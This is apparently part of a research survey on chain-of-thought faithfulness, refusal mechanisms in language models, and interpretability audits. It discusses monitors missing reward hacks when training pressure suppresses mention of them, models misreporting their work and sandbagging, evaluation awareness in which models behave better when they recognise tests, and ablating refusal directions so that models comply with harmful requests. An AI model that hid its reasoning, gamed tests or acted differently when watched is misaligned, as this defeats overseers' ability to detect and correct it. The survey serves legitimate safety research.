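If 30 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and 6 of those 30 mention the hint, the rate is 6/30, or 20 percent.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, used a looser version on 11 models in December 2025. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints were tags that seemed to mark an option as verified, and others said that a user who is usually correct thought that option was right. The models mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials (20.7 percent). This rate includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and had little reason to mention it, so it doesn't show how often models left out a hint that had influenced them.

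The rate varied enormously between models:

| Model | Trials in which it mentioned the hint |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.5 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0 percent |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32.3 percent |
| Grok 4 | 21.4 percent |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.0 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0 percent |

Some of this variation may come from the scoring. Mehta searched for keywords and counted phrases such as "note that" and "I see that" as mentions, so a model that often uses such phrases could have scored higher.

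In a further experiment with seven kinds of hint, models mentioned an appeal to a textbook 71.8 percent of the time but a user's belief only 43.6 percent of the time. They also followed the user's belief most often, in 45.5 percent of trials. This influence is especially important to monitor, because a model that tells users what they already believe can look helpful.

Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change how often they reported hints. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised that rate to 100 percent in the main experiment, but also lowered their accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made them follow the hints more often. In 220 control trials without a hint, models given the same instruction reported one 68.2 percent of the time.

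Those false reports also weaken Mehta's conclusion that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to mention them. After each answer, Mehta asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, and they said yes 99.4 percent of the time. But the question invites a yes, and the hint was still there for the model to find when it looked again, so a yes doesn't show what the model was using when it wrote its reasoning.

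Another difficulty is that a model may choose the hinted option for reasons of its own. Bürger and colleagues therefore compare how often the model gives the target answer with the hint in the prompt (p₁) and without it (p₀):

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the model chooses B in 80 percent of runs with the hint and 60 percent without it, R is 20/80, or 0.25. The hint must have contributed to at least a quarter of the B answers, provided it doesn't make the model more likely to reach B for other reasons. The true share could be higher, because the hint may also have influenced answers the model would have given anyway.

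The score is the share of B answers whose chains treat the hint as a reason, divided by R and capped at 1. If R is 0.25 and only 10 percent of the chains do so, the score is 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. A score below 1 means that the hint must have influenced some answers whose chains don't treat it as a reason. The method can't identify which answers the hint changed, and a model whose chains treated everything in the prompt as a reason would score 1.

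### Cutting, editing and resampling the text

Hint tests don't show whether the answer depends on what the model writes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested this by changing the chain of thought itself. In early answering, they cut the chain short and made the model answer at once. If the model gives the same answer after two of ten steps, it didn't need the other eight. They also removed steps and corrupted them. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that larger models may rely less on their stated reasoning than smaller ones. A likely reason is that larger models can answer more of the test questions without writing anything, in which case the result depends on the questions as much as on the models.

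*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) applies the idea to single steps. The researchers add small random amounts to the numbers in a step, make the model answer, and calculate

effect of a step = P(original answer | step intact) − P(original answer | step altered)

If the model keeps its original answer in 90 percent of cases with the step intact and 50 percent with it altered, the effect is 0.4. The researchers call steps with a real effect true thinking and the others decorative. They also repeat the test after altering the surrounding text, which matters when two steps contain the same number. If one copy is altered, the model can use the other, so each copy looks decorative when tested alone. Attention heads with backups likewise look unimportant when researchers disable them one at a time.

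Altering a model's written reasoning can also change the length of that reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models often recovered the right answer after such changes. However, random text often made their reasoning more than 50 percent longer, while paraphrasing the chain made it about 60 percent shorter for most models. A paraphrase is supposed to leave the reasoning unchanged, so it is a poor control if it makes the model stop reasoning early.

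In resampling, the researcher cuts the chain just before a step and lets the model write many new continuations, so the chain contains only text the model wrote. Suppose 90 of 100 continuations give the original answer when the model writes the same step again, but only 40 of 100 do when it writes something different. Then the step, or whatever tends to follow it, makes a large difference to the answer. Bogdan and colleagues explored this approach in 2025 and Macar and colleagues in 2026. Resampling takes a lot of compute because each comparison needs many new chains. It describes how the model tends to reason after such a step, while a user with one particular chain may want to know what a sentence did in that chain.

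Wei and colleagues designed a method called AttriCoT for this narrower question. It divides the prompt and the output into units, such as sentences, and removes them one at a time. The model then processes the remaining text without writing anything new, and AttriCoT records the average log probability per token of each later unit. It fits these numbers with a linear model:

log P(unit t) ≈ γ_t + Σ_s α_s,t [prompt unit s is present] + Σ_τ β_τ,t [earlier output unit τ is present]

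Each bracket is 1 if the unit is in the text and 0 if it is missing, γ_t is a constant, and the coefficients α and β are the importance scores. If removing "so x = 6" lowers the average log probability of the final answer from −0.1 to −1.3, the score for that step and the answer is about 1.2. Removing one unit shows its effect on every later unit at once, so scoring all the pairs in a prompt and chain with 40 units takes only about 40 runs.

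The researchers tested how well AttriCoT's scores matched the effect of removing units from the text, using four open models with 8 billion to 14 billion parameters. On school mathematics, AttriCoT did up to 15 to 30 percent better, depending on the model, than a method from Bogdan and colleagues that masks sentences. It did up to 70 to 165 percent better than scores obtained by prompting a language model, which is a reason not to judge a step's importance by how important it sounds. However, AttriCoT measures how probable the existing text remains after a removal, so it doesn't account for other text the model might have written to reach the same answer.

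### Changing the activations behind the text

In all these tests, the model can read the altered text and react to it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text editing with activation patching on the same problems. The model read a list of facts of the form "The r of X is Y" about made-up names, so it couldn't have learned the answers in training. It had to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each name it reached.

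For each step, the researchers prepared a second prompt in which one fact led to a different name and therefore to a different final answer. They could then replace the name in the written chain, or leave the text unchanged and patch in the second run's activations at the name's position. In both cases, there is only one correct prediction for the new answer, as in an interchange intervention.

In Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, editing the text produced the predicted answer 88.2 percent of the time. Patching at layer 8 did so 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent for patches at random positions. The gap between editing and patching at layer 8 was about 20 points on two-step problems and 7 points on six-step problems. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, patching worked for 68 percent of steps in two-step problems but only 30 percent in six-step problems. On the longest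 problems, most of the smaller model's written reasoning seems not to have determined its answer in the way the text suggests.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates causal faithfulness. But patching may understate it. When they patched the relevant fact in the prompt and let the model regenerate the whole chain, the answer changed as predicted only 83 percent of the time, although this patch should have been the most likely to change the answer. A patch at layer 8 also leaves the original name in the earlier layers, where later tokens can still attend to it.

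Kang and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers in small written steps, such as "511 + 30 = 541". In 256 standardised chains, they changed a digit in one input to a step, for example turning 511 into 611, and checked whether the model then wrote 641. On average, the next number changed to match only 39.3 percent of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

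Kang and colleagues infer that, in at least half of the copying cases, the model had already determined its answer independently of its written reasoning. This inference is too strong, because the earlier numbers were still in the text and the model could have added them again. Their later experiments also suggest that the edit contributed to the problem.

In a sample of 60 continuations that the model wrote after a mistake was edited into its reasoning, it openly corrected the mistake in 44. In 2, it carried the mistake through to a wrong answer, as one would expect if it were simply following the text. In the other 14, it reached the right answer without acknowledging the mistake. For example, after an edit had turned 252 + 175 into a sum beginning "252 + 500", the model added "− 325" so that the total came out right. Here the model was clearly justifying an answer it was already heading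 for. The open corrections are harder to interpret, but they show that the model often reacts to an edit.

To find out how it reacts, the researchers froze the attention patterns, which determine where each head reads from. They studied one step in the addition:

| Attention during the edited step | Result changed to match the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1 percent |
| Copied from edited chains for other problems | 14.7 percent |
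| Copied from unedited chains for other problems | 73.3 percent |

The model apparently detects that something is wrong and then attends less to the altered number. When the researchers forced it to keep its normal attention pattern, it used the number most of the time. The middle row shows that freezing attention alone does not produce the higher figure. Altering the number in layers 5 to 19 usually changed the result. Earlier changes usually didn't, because the model still had time to detect the problem, and later ones usually didn't, because it had already computed its answer.

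So an ordinary, unedited chain may influence the answer more than an editing test suggests. The 73.3 percent is not the true figure either, because a model running on attention patterns from another problem is also in an unusual state. Backup heads cause a similar problem for ablations, but a backup head usually does the same job as the head it replaces. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the intervention seems to change the very thing they were trying to measure, which is whether the written reasoning is a cause or a justification. The attention result comes from one model and a task it may be able to do without writing, so it would be useful to repeat the test on problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning.

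A model may react to an edit without being able to report it. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that reasoning models had only a slight ability to tell whether someone had altered their chains. They did about as well with other models' chains as with their own. Researchers therefore can't rule out this kind of interference by asking the model whether it noticed anything.

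The difference between the tasks probably explains why text editing overstated the effect of written reasoning on the answer in one study and understated it in the other. In the lookup problems, a wrong name leads to an answer as easily as the right one does, but in arithmetic, any model that can add can easily detect a wrong sum. No fixed correction would make editing tests accurate for both kinds of task.

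None of these experiments compares the text with the concepts active inside the model. Wang and colleagues, who ablated the sparse-autoencoder features shared by direct and reasoned answers, use the resulting fall in the answer's probability as a measure of faithfulness:

Δp = P(answer | features intact) − P(answer | shared features removed)

The size of the effect was almost unrelated to how much the two ways of answering overlapped in features. When the overlap was higher than usual, the chance of a larger effect than usual rose only from 50 to 54 percent. Similar activations are therefore weak evidence that the written reasoning and the direct answer have the same causes.

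The effect also depended on the layer. It was high through most of the network in Qwen3 models but concentrated in a few layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so testing only one layer could give almost any result. Within a model family, larger models generally scored higher. This doesn't contradict the evidence from Lanham and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. A large model may be able to answer without its chain and still use the same features when it writes one.

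Wang and colleagues found in a case study that some of the features that mattered most represented concepts that never appeared in the chain of thought. This is direct evidence that the written reasoning was incomplete. But they examined the features only at the position of the answer, so their test can't show that any written step caused those features to activate.

### When an incomplete chain is enough

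Developers don't need a full account of a model's computation to catch it cheating. If the model writes that it will change a test so that faulty code passes, a monitor can flag this without knowing where the idea came from. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* accepts that a chain can be incomplete and still be informative. Monitorability is a more modest property than full explanation. It is the extent to which someone reading the chain can predict a particular thing about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

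In a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which Bürger and colleagues cite, monitors that read the reasoning of frontier models were highly reliable at detecting cheating on coding tasks. Results for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, were mixed. Hint tests have produced many of the clearest failures. Following a hint is particularly hard to monitor because it takes almost no reasoning.

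Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that these failures came from tasks in which the model could choose an answer internally and then write a justification. When a task is too hard for that, they argued, the model has to use the chain of thought as working memory, so the important steps must appear in the text. Bürger and colleagues report that monitoring was perfect or nearly perfect in the experiments where Emmons and colleagues made the reasoning necessary. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a similar finding by Von Arx and colleagues that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, which supports the first half of the argument.

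Bürger and colleagues then tested whether necessity is enough. They chose difficult classification problems, such as identifying one of ten thyroid conditions from a patient's records. They removed one fact at a time from the prompt, generated up to 2,000 chains for each version, and calculated R as in a hint test. This time, they counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain, so the model can't have been justifying a diagnosis it had already made.

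The chains still left out factors that influenced the answers. With Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct thyroid diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 percent. The chains almost never gave either as a reason, although they often repeated the patient's details at the start. A language model did the labelling and agreed with human labels about 95 percent of the time. On a second medical dataset, the chains also under-reported the influence of age and sex.

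The researchers also tested whether the model needs the chain only for the difficult part of the diagnosis, such as interpreting laboratory values, and then takes a fact such as the patient's sex into account in one silent step at the end. They took chains that the model had written without being given the fact and stopped each one at the point where its answer no longer changed. They then added the fact to the prompt, held the internal state of the chain fixed, and recalculated the answer. This produced only about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the reasoning, even though the text didn't mention the fact. Why this happens is still unknown. Perhaps the fact shifts many small judgements about other things.

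This result narrows the argument from necessity but does not refute it. Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work when a model has to spend many consecutive tokens reasoning about what the monitor is meant to detect, and they think Emmons and colleagues tested such cases. A complicated plan to sabotage a project would probably require such reasoning, but a bias against certain patients or job applicants would not. A developer can therefore reasonably rely on the chain of thought more for detecting sabotage of this kind than for detecting bias. But the experiments used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. A more capable model can do more reasoning without writing it down, so tasks that force a small model to reveal its reasoning may not force a frontier model to do so.

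Some misconduct may not involve any reasoning that a monitor could recognise. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, examines cases where models misrepresent their work. The chain of thought often contains no plan to deceive, only something like "Let me summarize what I've done." It is unclear whether the model intends to deceive or is following a habit that happens to produce false reports. To catch such reports, a monitor would have to compare them with the work itself.

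### Training that changes what models write

Monitoring also depends on how developers train the model, because they can apply training pressure to its written reasoning as well as its answers. If this pressure discourages reward hacks, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, the model may stop hacking or may only stop writing about it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examines the effect of such pressure in an existing training run. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. Someone monitoring the run by counting those words would have concluded that hacking had fallen sharply. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.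 If the number of hacks grew by 26 percent, then for every 100 hacks at the start, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell from about 89 to 80.

In a comparable run without this direct pressure on the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the pressure made the model stop writing about it in the first run. The first run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the exact figures may not apply to Gemini 4 Argon or other frontier models.

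A model might also keep things out of its chain of thought without any such pressure if it can control what it writes there well enough. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a benchmark that measures this control, and that Gemini models generally have more control than OpenAI's. The benchmark did not exist when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, so nobody could have known this at the time.

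## Refusal and its competing causal explanations

When a chat model refuses a harmful request, it often does so in its first few words, so there may be no written reasoning to check. To explain the refusal, researchers have to look at the model's activations. They have found reliable ways to make open models refuse more or less, but they disagree about what normally produces a refusal.

### One direction in 13 models

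The best-known account comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions to get a set of candidate directions, then kept the one that worked best in trial interventions.

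To test necessity, they removed this direction from the models' activations and gave the models 100 harmful instructions. The models, which normally refused nearly all of these, often complied. To test sufficiency, they added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began refusing them. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

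These results show that researchers can use the direction to control refusal, but it is necessary and sufficient only in a narrow sense. It is necessary in that removing it mostly stops refusal, though refusal may also need other things. It is sufficient in that adding enough of it produces a refusal, but ordinary refusals may arise in some other way.

An invented example shows how two directions could both pass these tests. Suppose a model refuses when a total score exceeds 5, and a harmful request adds 4 along direction A and 3 along direction B. Removing A leaves 3 and removing B leaves 4, so the model complies in both cases. Adding 6 along either direction makes it refuse a harmless request. A researcher who tested only A would find it necessary and sufficient, and might never look for B.

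Later results suggest that refusal involves more than one such contribution. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found a direction for refusing harmful requests that was highly consistent across tasks. Removing it lowered the refusal rate from 68 to 20 percent, so something else must have produced the remaining refusals.

### Several directions with similar effects

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for other directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They used gradient descent, instead of comparing average activations, to find directions that controlled refusal with few side effects. They found regions, which they call cones, in which any mixture of up to five basic directions has this effect.

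The basic directions are at right angles to one another, but they are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Removing one direction also weakened another at right angles to it in later layers. The researchers therefore looked for directions that stay equally strong when the others are removed. They found several, although each new one had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had more effect than removing one, which is what we would expect if each contributed separately.

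A search that rewards control over refusal might still find directions that the model does not normally use, much as learned maps can create parasite features. To address this, Wollschläger and colleagues showed that specially optimised text could weaken one of the directions without anyone editing the activations directly. This shows that inputs can affect the direction, but not that it contributes to ordinary refusals. They also acknowledge that they optimised every direction for the same target responses, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

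*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared reasons for refusing, using 11 sets of prompts that covered harmful requests, questions with missing information, tasks the model cannot do, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for these sets typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

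Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless made the model refuse much more often, whether or not the request was harmful. The directions differed mainly in how they made it refuse. One led it to stress that it was not human, while others produced moral objections or brief expressions of confusion. At the strengths used for the main results, the models refused nearly everything, which would hide many differences between the directions, but a similar pattern appeared at lower strengths.

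Removing directions gave less uniform results. Without the safety direction, the model still refused about 30 to 50 percent of requests in the groups unrelated to safety. A direction estimated from all 11 sets together accounted for most refusals in three models, while directions from single sets usually accounted for few. Many directions are therefore sufficient for refusal, but far fewer are necessary for refusals in general.

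The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to look for features behind these directions, and found a small core that many kinds of refusal share and a larger number specific to certain topics or styles. This would explain why different directions have similar effects, since each contains some of the shared core. But Joad and colleagues also cite *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, in which Prakash, Yeo and colleagues found backup refusal features that stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones.

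### Recognising harm and refusing

A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests might represent harm, the decision to refuse, or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that models represent the two separately. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the full prompt, a few formatting tokens later, activations clustered by whether the model would refuse. When the model was about to accept a harmful request, its activations therefore resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position, but those for accepted requests at the second.

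Adding either direction can cause a refusal, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They gave the model a harmless request, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

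The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects more than the tendency to refuse. The second is harder to interpret because, as a reader pointed out in a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may simply promote words that express refusal in a given context. If so, the direction could have kept the answer at "No" regardless of what the model represented about harm.

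Other measurements disagree about how separate the two directions are:

- *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.86 in five models, and concludes that harmfulness and refusal largely share a direction. Even so, between about a quarter and a half of each direction, by squared length, is distinct from the other.
- *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds only weak similarity between harmfulness and a direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones.
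- *HARC* (2026) finds that in Llama-3.1-8B the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in late layers.

These studies may not contradict one another, since they define the directions differently and measure them at different points. But their results show that no single number describes how separate harmfulness and refusal are.

### Tracing what leads to the direction

Even finding an accurate direction doesn't show how the model computes it or how later layers use it. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) investigated both in Qwen2.5-7B. They ranked the connections before a chosen layer by how much each contributed to the activation along the refusal direction.

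Disabling the top 3,000 connections lowered the log-odds of refusal from 4.9 to −9.7, where positive numbers favour refusal. Disabling random sets left them between 4.5 and 4.7. The researchers then restored only the component along the refusal direction, a single number at each prompt token. The log-odds rose to 4.1, recovering 94 percent of the loss. This supports a path claim, because most of the effect of those connections on refusal passed through the direction. But the researchers had selected the connections for their influence on that direction, so other parts of the model might affect refusal by different routes.

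They also found a circuit after the chosen layer that carried 93 percent of the effect of steering, while a random circuit of the same size carried none. They warn that the model may not use this circuit without steering. With sycophancy, for example, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a small circuit carried nearly all the effect of steering, but changing the sycophancy direction alone accounted for less than a third of the difference that instructions normally make.

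### An audit of methods for selecting neurons

Many studies rank the parts of a model by importance and treat the top of the list as the mechanism. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether such rankings predict the effect of removing those parts. The parts were rows of weights, each of which produces one number in a layer's output, and removing a row meant setting its weights to zero.

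They first removed the 30 percent of rows that each method ranked least important and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. They also checked whether each ranking stayed the same when they used 128 text samples instead of 8. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Basis for the ranking | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
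| Random | Chance | – | 762,286 |
| Magnitude | Size of the weights | – | 1,050,000 |
| Wanda | Size of the weights and their inputs | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | Size of the row's output | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Contributions traced backwards from the output | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients (IG) | Gradients averaged along a path from zero | 0.965 | 98 |
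| Consensus-2 | Average of the LRP and IG rankings | 0.945 | 66 |

Wanda and mean activation were the two most stable methods, but removing the rows they ranked as unimportant wrecked the model. LRP was the least stable of the five methods scored for stability, but removing the rows it ranked as unimportant did far less damage. A ranking can evidently be wrong in the same way every time, so repeating the procedure on more data is a poor check of causal faithfulness.

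A method might also do well because it picks the right layers, even if its choice of rows within them is no better than chance. To test this, the researchers removed as many rows from each layer as the method had, but chose the rows at random. For IG, this raised perplexity from 98 to 1,301, so its choice of rows mattered. For LRP, perplexity fell from 830 to 459, so its large advantage over the random ranking seems to come from its choice of layers. The paper does not discuss this weakness when it presents these controls as support for Consensus-2.

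In the second test, the researchers looked for rows whose removal would make a model refuse harmful requests but not similar harmless ones. They tried LRP, IG and random selection on four models, and added Consensus-2 and mean activation on Llama-3.1-8B. On that model, removing the rows selected by LRP, IG or Consensus-2 raised refusal of requests involving hate or crime to between 82 and 95 percent, while the model refused at most 8 percent of the matched harmless requests. Removing the rows selected by mean activation lowered refusal of hateful requests from 49 to 12 percent.

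This time, LRP clearly beat random rows from the same layers:

| Topic | Refusal with LRP's rows removed | Refusal with random rows removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81 percent | 27 percent |
| Crime | 93 percent | 26 percent |
| Adult content | 50 percent | 4 percent |
| Medical | 77 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Legal | 56 percent | 0.5 percent |

For medical and legal requests, the researchers had to remove 10 percent of the model's weight rows, which destroyed much of its general ability. The edits also made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 57 to 88 percent of harmless requests designed to look harmful, up from 30 percent, so the new refusals depended partly on how harmful a request looked. The layer-matched refusal test covered only LRP and only this model.

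LRP and IG produced refusal by removing largely different rows. Of all the rows in either method's top 1 percent, only 3 to 6 percent were in both. That is about ten times the overlap expected by chance, but far too little for the two lists to describe the same parts. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant and that each edit is one of many that would work.

They did not test whether any of these rows are necessary for refusal in the original model. Their edits create new refusals by removing parts that favour compliance, and the original model may refuse by other means. Rows from the two lists could also push the residual stream in the same direction, which would make them parts of one mechanism. The audit is strong evidence against calling either list "the refusal neurons", but weaker evidence that models normally have many independent ways to refuse.

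### How Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses

Lindsey and colleagues instead traced a single refusal by Claude 3.5 Haiku back to the request. They asked it for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku will advertise either product alone but refuses to advertise the combination.

In the attribution graph, features for the two chemicals activate features for the danger of mixing them. These activate "harmful request" features, which lead to refusal features and then to the "I" that begins Haiku's usual apology. The refusal features also suppress a separate group of features for warning the user.

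The researchers tested this chain by suppressing parts of it. When they suppressed the features for the chemical danger, Haiku wrote the advertisement, though it later added a warning. When they suppressed the "harmful request" features, it wrote something closer to a public safety announcement, evidently because it still represented the danger. When they suppressed the features that recognise a conversation between a user and an assistant, it gave an immediate warning instead of its usual refusal. These different outcomes support the proposed steps better than a fall in refusals alone would. However, as in many of the Haiku experiments, the researchers pushed the features well outside their usual range, here to two or three times their normal strength in the opposite direction.

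To look beyond one prompt, the researchers made graphs for 200 harmful requests and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused. The features fell into several loose groups, which suggested a mechanism more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier. Features for specific harms fed into the general "harmful request" features. The researchers suspect that the model learns about individual harms from ordinary text and that later training connects them to refusal.

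Haiku's failures fit this account but also show where it is incomplete. In one case, Haiku began to answer a disguised request about a weapon. Features for the weapon were active, but features for a request to make one were not. When the researchers activated one of these inactive features, Haiku could refuse immediately. Because the graphs omit inactive features, the researchers had to find this likely cause by comparing prompts. For the request with scrambled spelling, error nodes prevented even this limited explanation.

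### Which accounts conflict

Later work mostly supports the 2024 result as a claim that one direction gives strong control over refusing harmful requests. Nearly everything researchers have found since conflicts with the stronger claim that this direction is the whole mechanism of refusal. Some refusals survive without the direction, others have different causes, and several directions can control the same behaviour.

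The separation of harm from refusal and the chain of features in Haiku are best understood as the same process described at different levels of detail. Both have a stage that represents harm and a later one that produces the refusal. A single refusal direction could summarise the later stage, while the shared and specialised features would be its parts. This combined explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from different models and no one has tested it as a whole.

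A single scale from compliance to refusal also cannot account for Haiku's warnings. Suppressing the "harmful request" features reduced refusal, but Haiku still did not do what the user wanted. A developer who measured only the refusal rate would miss the difference between a warning and compliance.

The distinction also matters for monitoring, because if harm and refusal were the same representation, a monitor that read it would fail whenever an attack suppressed refusal. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor from Qwen2's harmfulness representation. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, it was 75 percent accurate, compared with 17.8 percent for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 8B. This result covers only one kind of attack, but it suggests that a model can still represent a request as harmful when it fails to refuse.

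## Audits of deployed models for hidden evaluation awareness and misconduct

An audit usually begins with something odd that one model has done, whereas the refusal experiments began with a behaviour researchers could name in advance and prompts they had sorted into harmful and harmless. For example, a developer finds that a model close to release sometimes answers English questions in Russian, or that it has stopped failing a safety test that earlier models failed, and wants to know why. Nobody designed the mechanism, so there is no known answer to check a hypothesis against, and the behaviour may be too rare or fragile to test in thousands of trials.

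Audits examine more capable models than most laboratory studies do. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model in 2025, was the company's first to include evaluations based on mechanistic interpretability.

Auditors might detect a state in the model, such as a representation that it is being tested. They might also intervene on that state to change the model's behaviour. Explaining why the state arose is harder, because it means tracing the state back to something in the prompt or in training. A developer can detect and suppress a state without knowing where it came from.

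### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its safety tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. It undermines safety testing because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in normal use. Fortune (2025) reported that during a test of whether Sonnet 4.5 would go along with a user's political views, the model wrote "I think you're testing me" and asked the evaluators to be honest about it.

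Anthropic's alignment tests had measured Sonnet 4.5's rate of misconduct at 0 percent. Either training had made the model better behaved or the model had become better at spotting the tests. To find out which, Anthropic's researchers looked for representations of evaluation awareness in the model's activations. According to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, representations of "fake or suspicious content" and of "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training. They were also active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

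The researchers then steered the model away from these representations. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that they used both sparse-autoencoder features and directions derived from contrasting prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fiction and another that calls it real. The model wrote much less often that it was in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. The measured rate of misconduct rose from 0 to roughly 8 percent.

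Interpreting a rise like this requires comparing it with the effect of steering at the same strength along random or unrelated directions. Steering can push a model into unusual states, where it might stop behaving as it was trained to, whatever the direction represents. If steering along unrelated directions raised misconduct to 3 percent, for example, only the other 5 points could be evidence about evaluation awareness.

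Even with a good control, the 8 percent figure would not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. A representation of suspicious content presumably also helps a model notice scams and forged instructions, so suppressing it may make the model more gullible in general, as well as less aware of tests.

In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger Zvi doubts that evaluation awareness is the main reason for the model's better scores, because its behaviour also improved on tests that had no clues to distinguish them from real use. This is a good argument that better training accounts for part of the improvement. The steering result suggests that awareness accounts for another part, but does not show which training examples taught the model to recognise tests.

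Later models also showed signs of recognising tests. Anthropic withheld full results from its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often wrote that they were tests, according to the system card quoted by Simon Willison. The company expected that Haiku also recognised the tests in runs where it didn't mention them. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

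### Turning activations into text

Researchers need to know what to look for before they can suppress a representation, but in an audit they may have only a strange transcript and a vague suspicion. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for this situation, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone.

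If h is the activation, z the text and ĥ the reconstruction, the training objective and the usual score are

error = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

variance explained = 1 − error / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an error of 1 and the NLA gives an error of 0.3, the NLA explains 70 percent of the variance. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for text that leads to better reconstructions.

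Both models need preparation, because a language model has never been given one of its own middle-layer activations in place of a word and at first writes nonsense about it. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text and asked it what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. After this step, the reconstructions typically explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations, and the full training raised this to between 60 and 80 percent.

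The reward does not require the explanations to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

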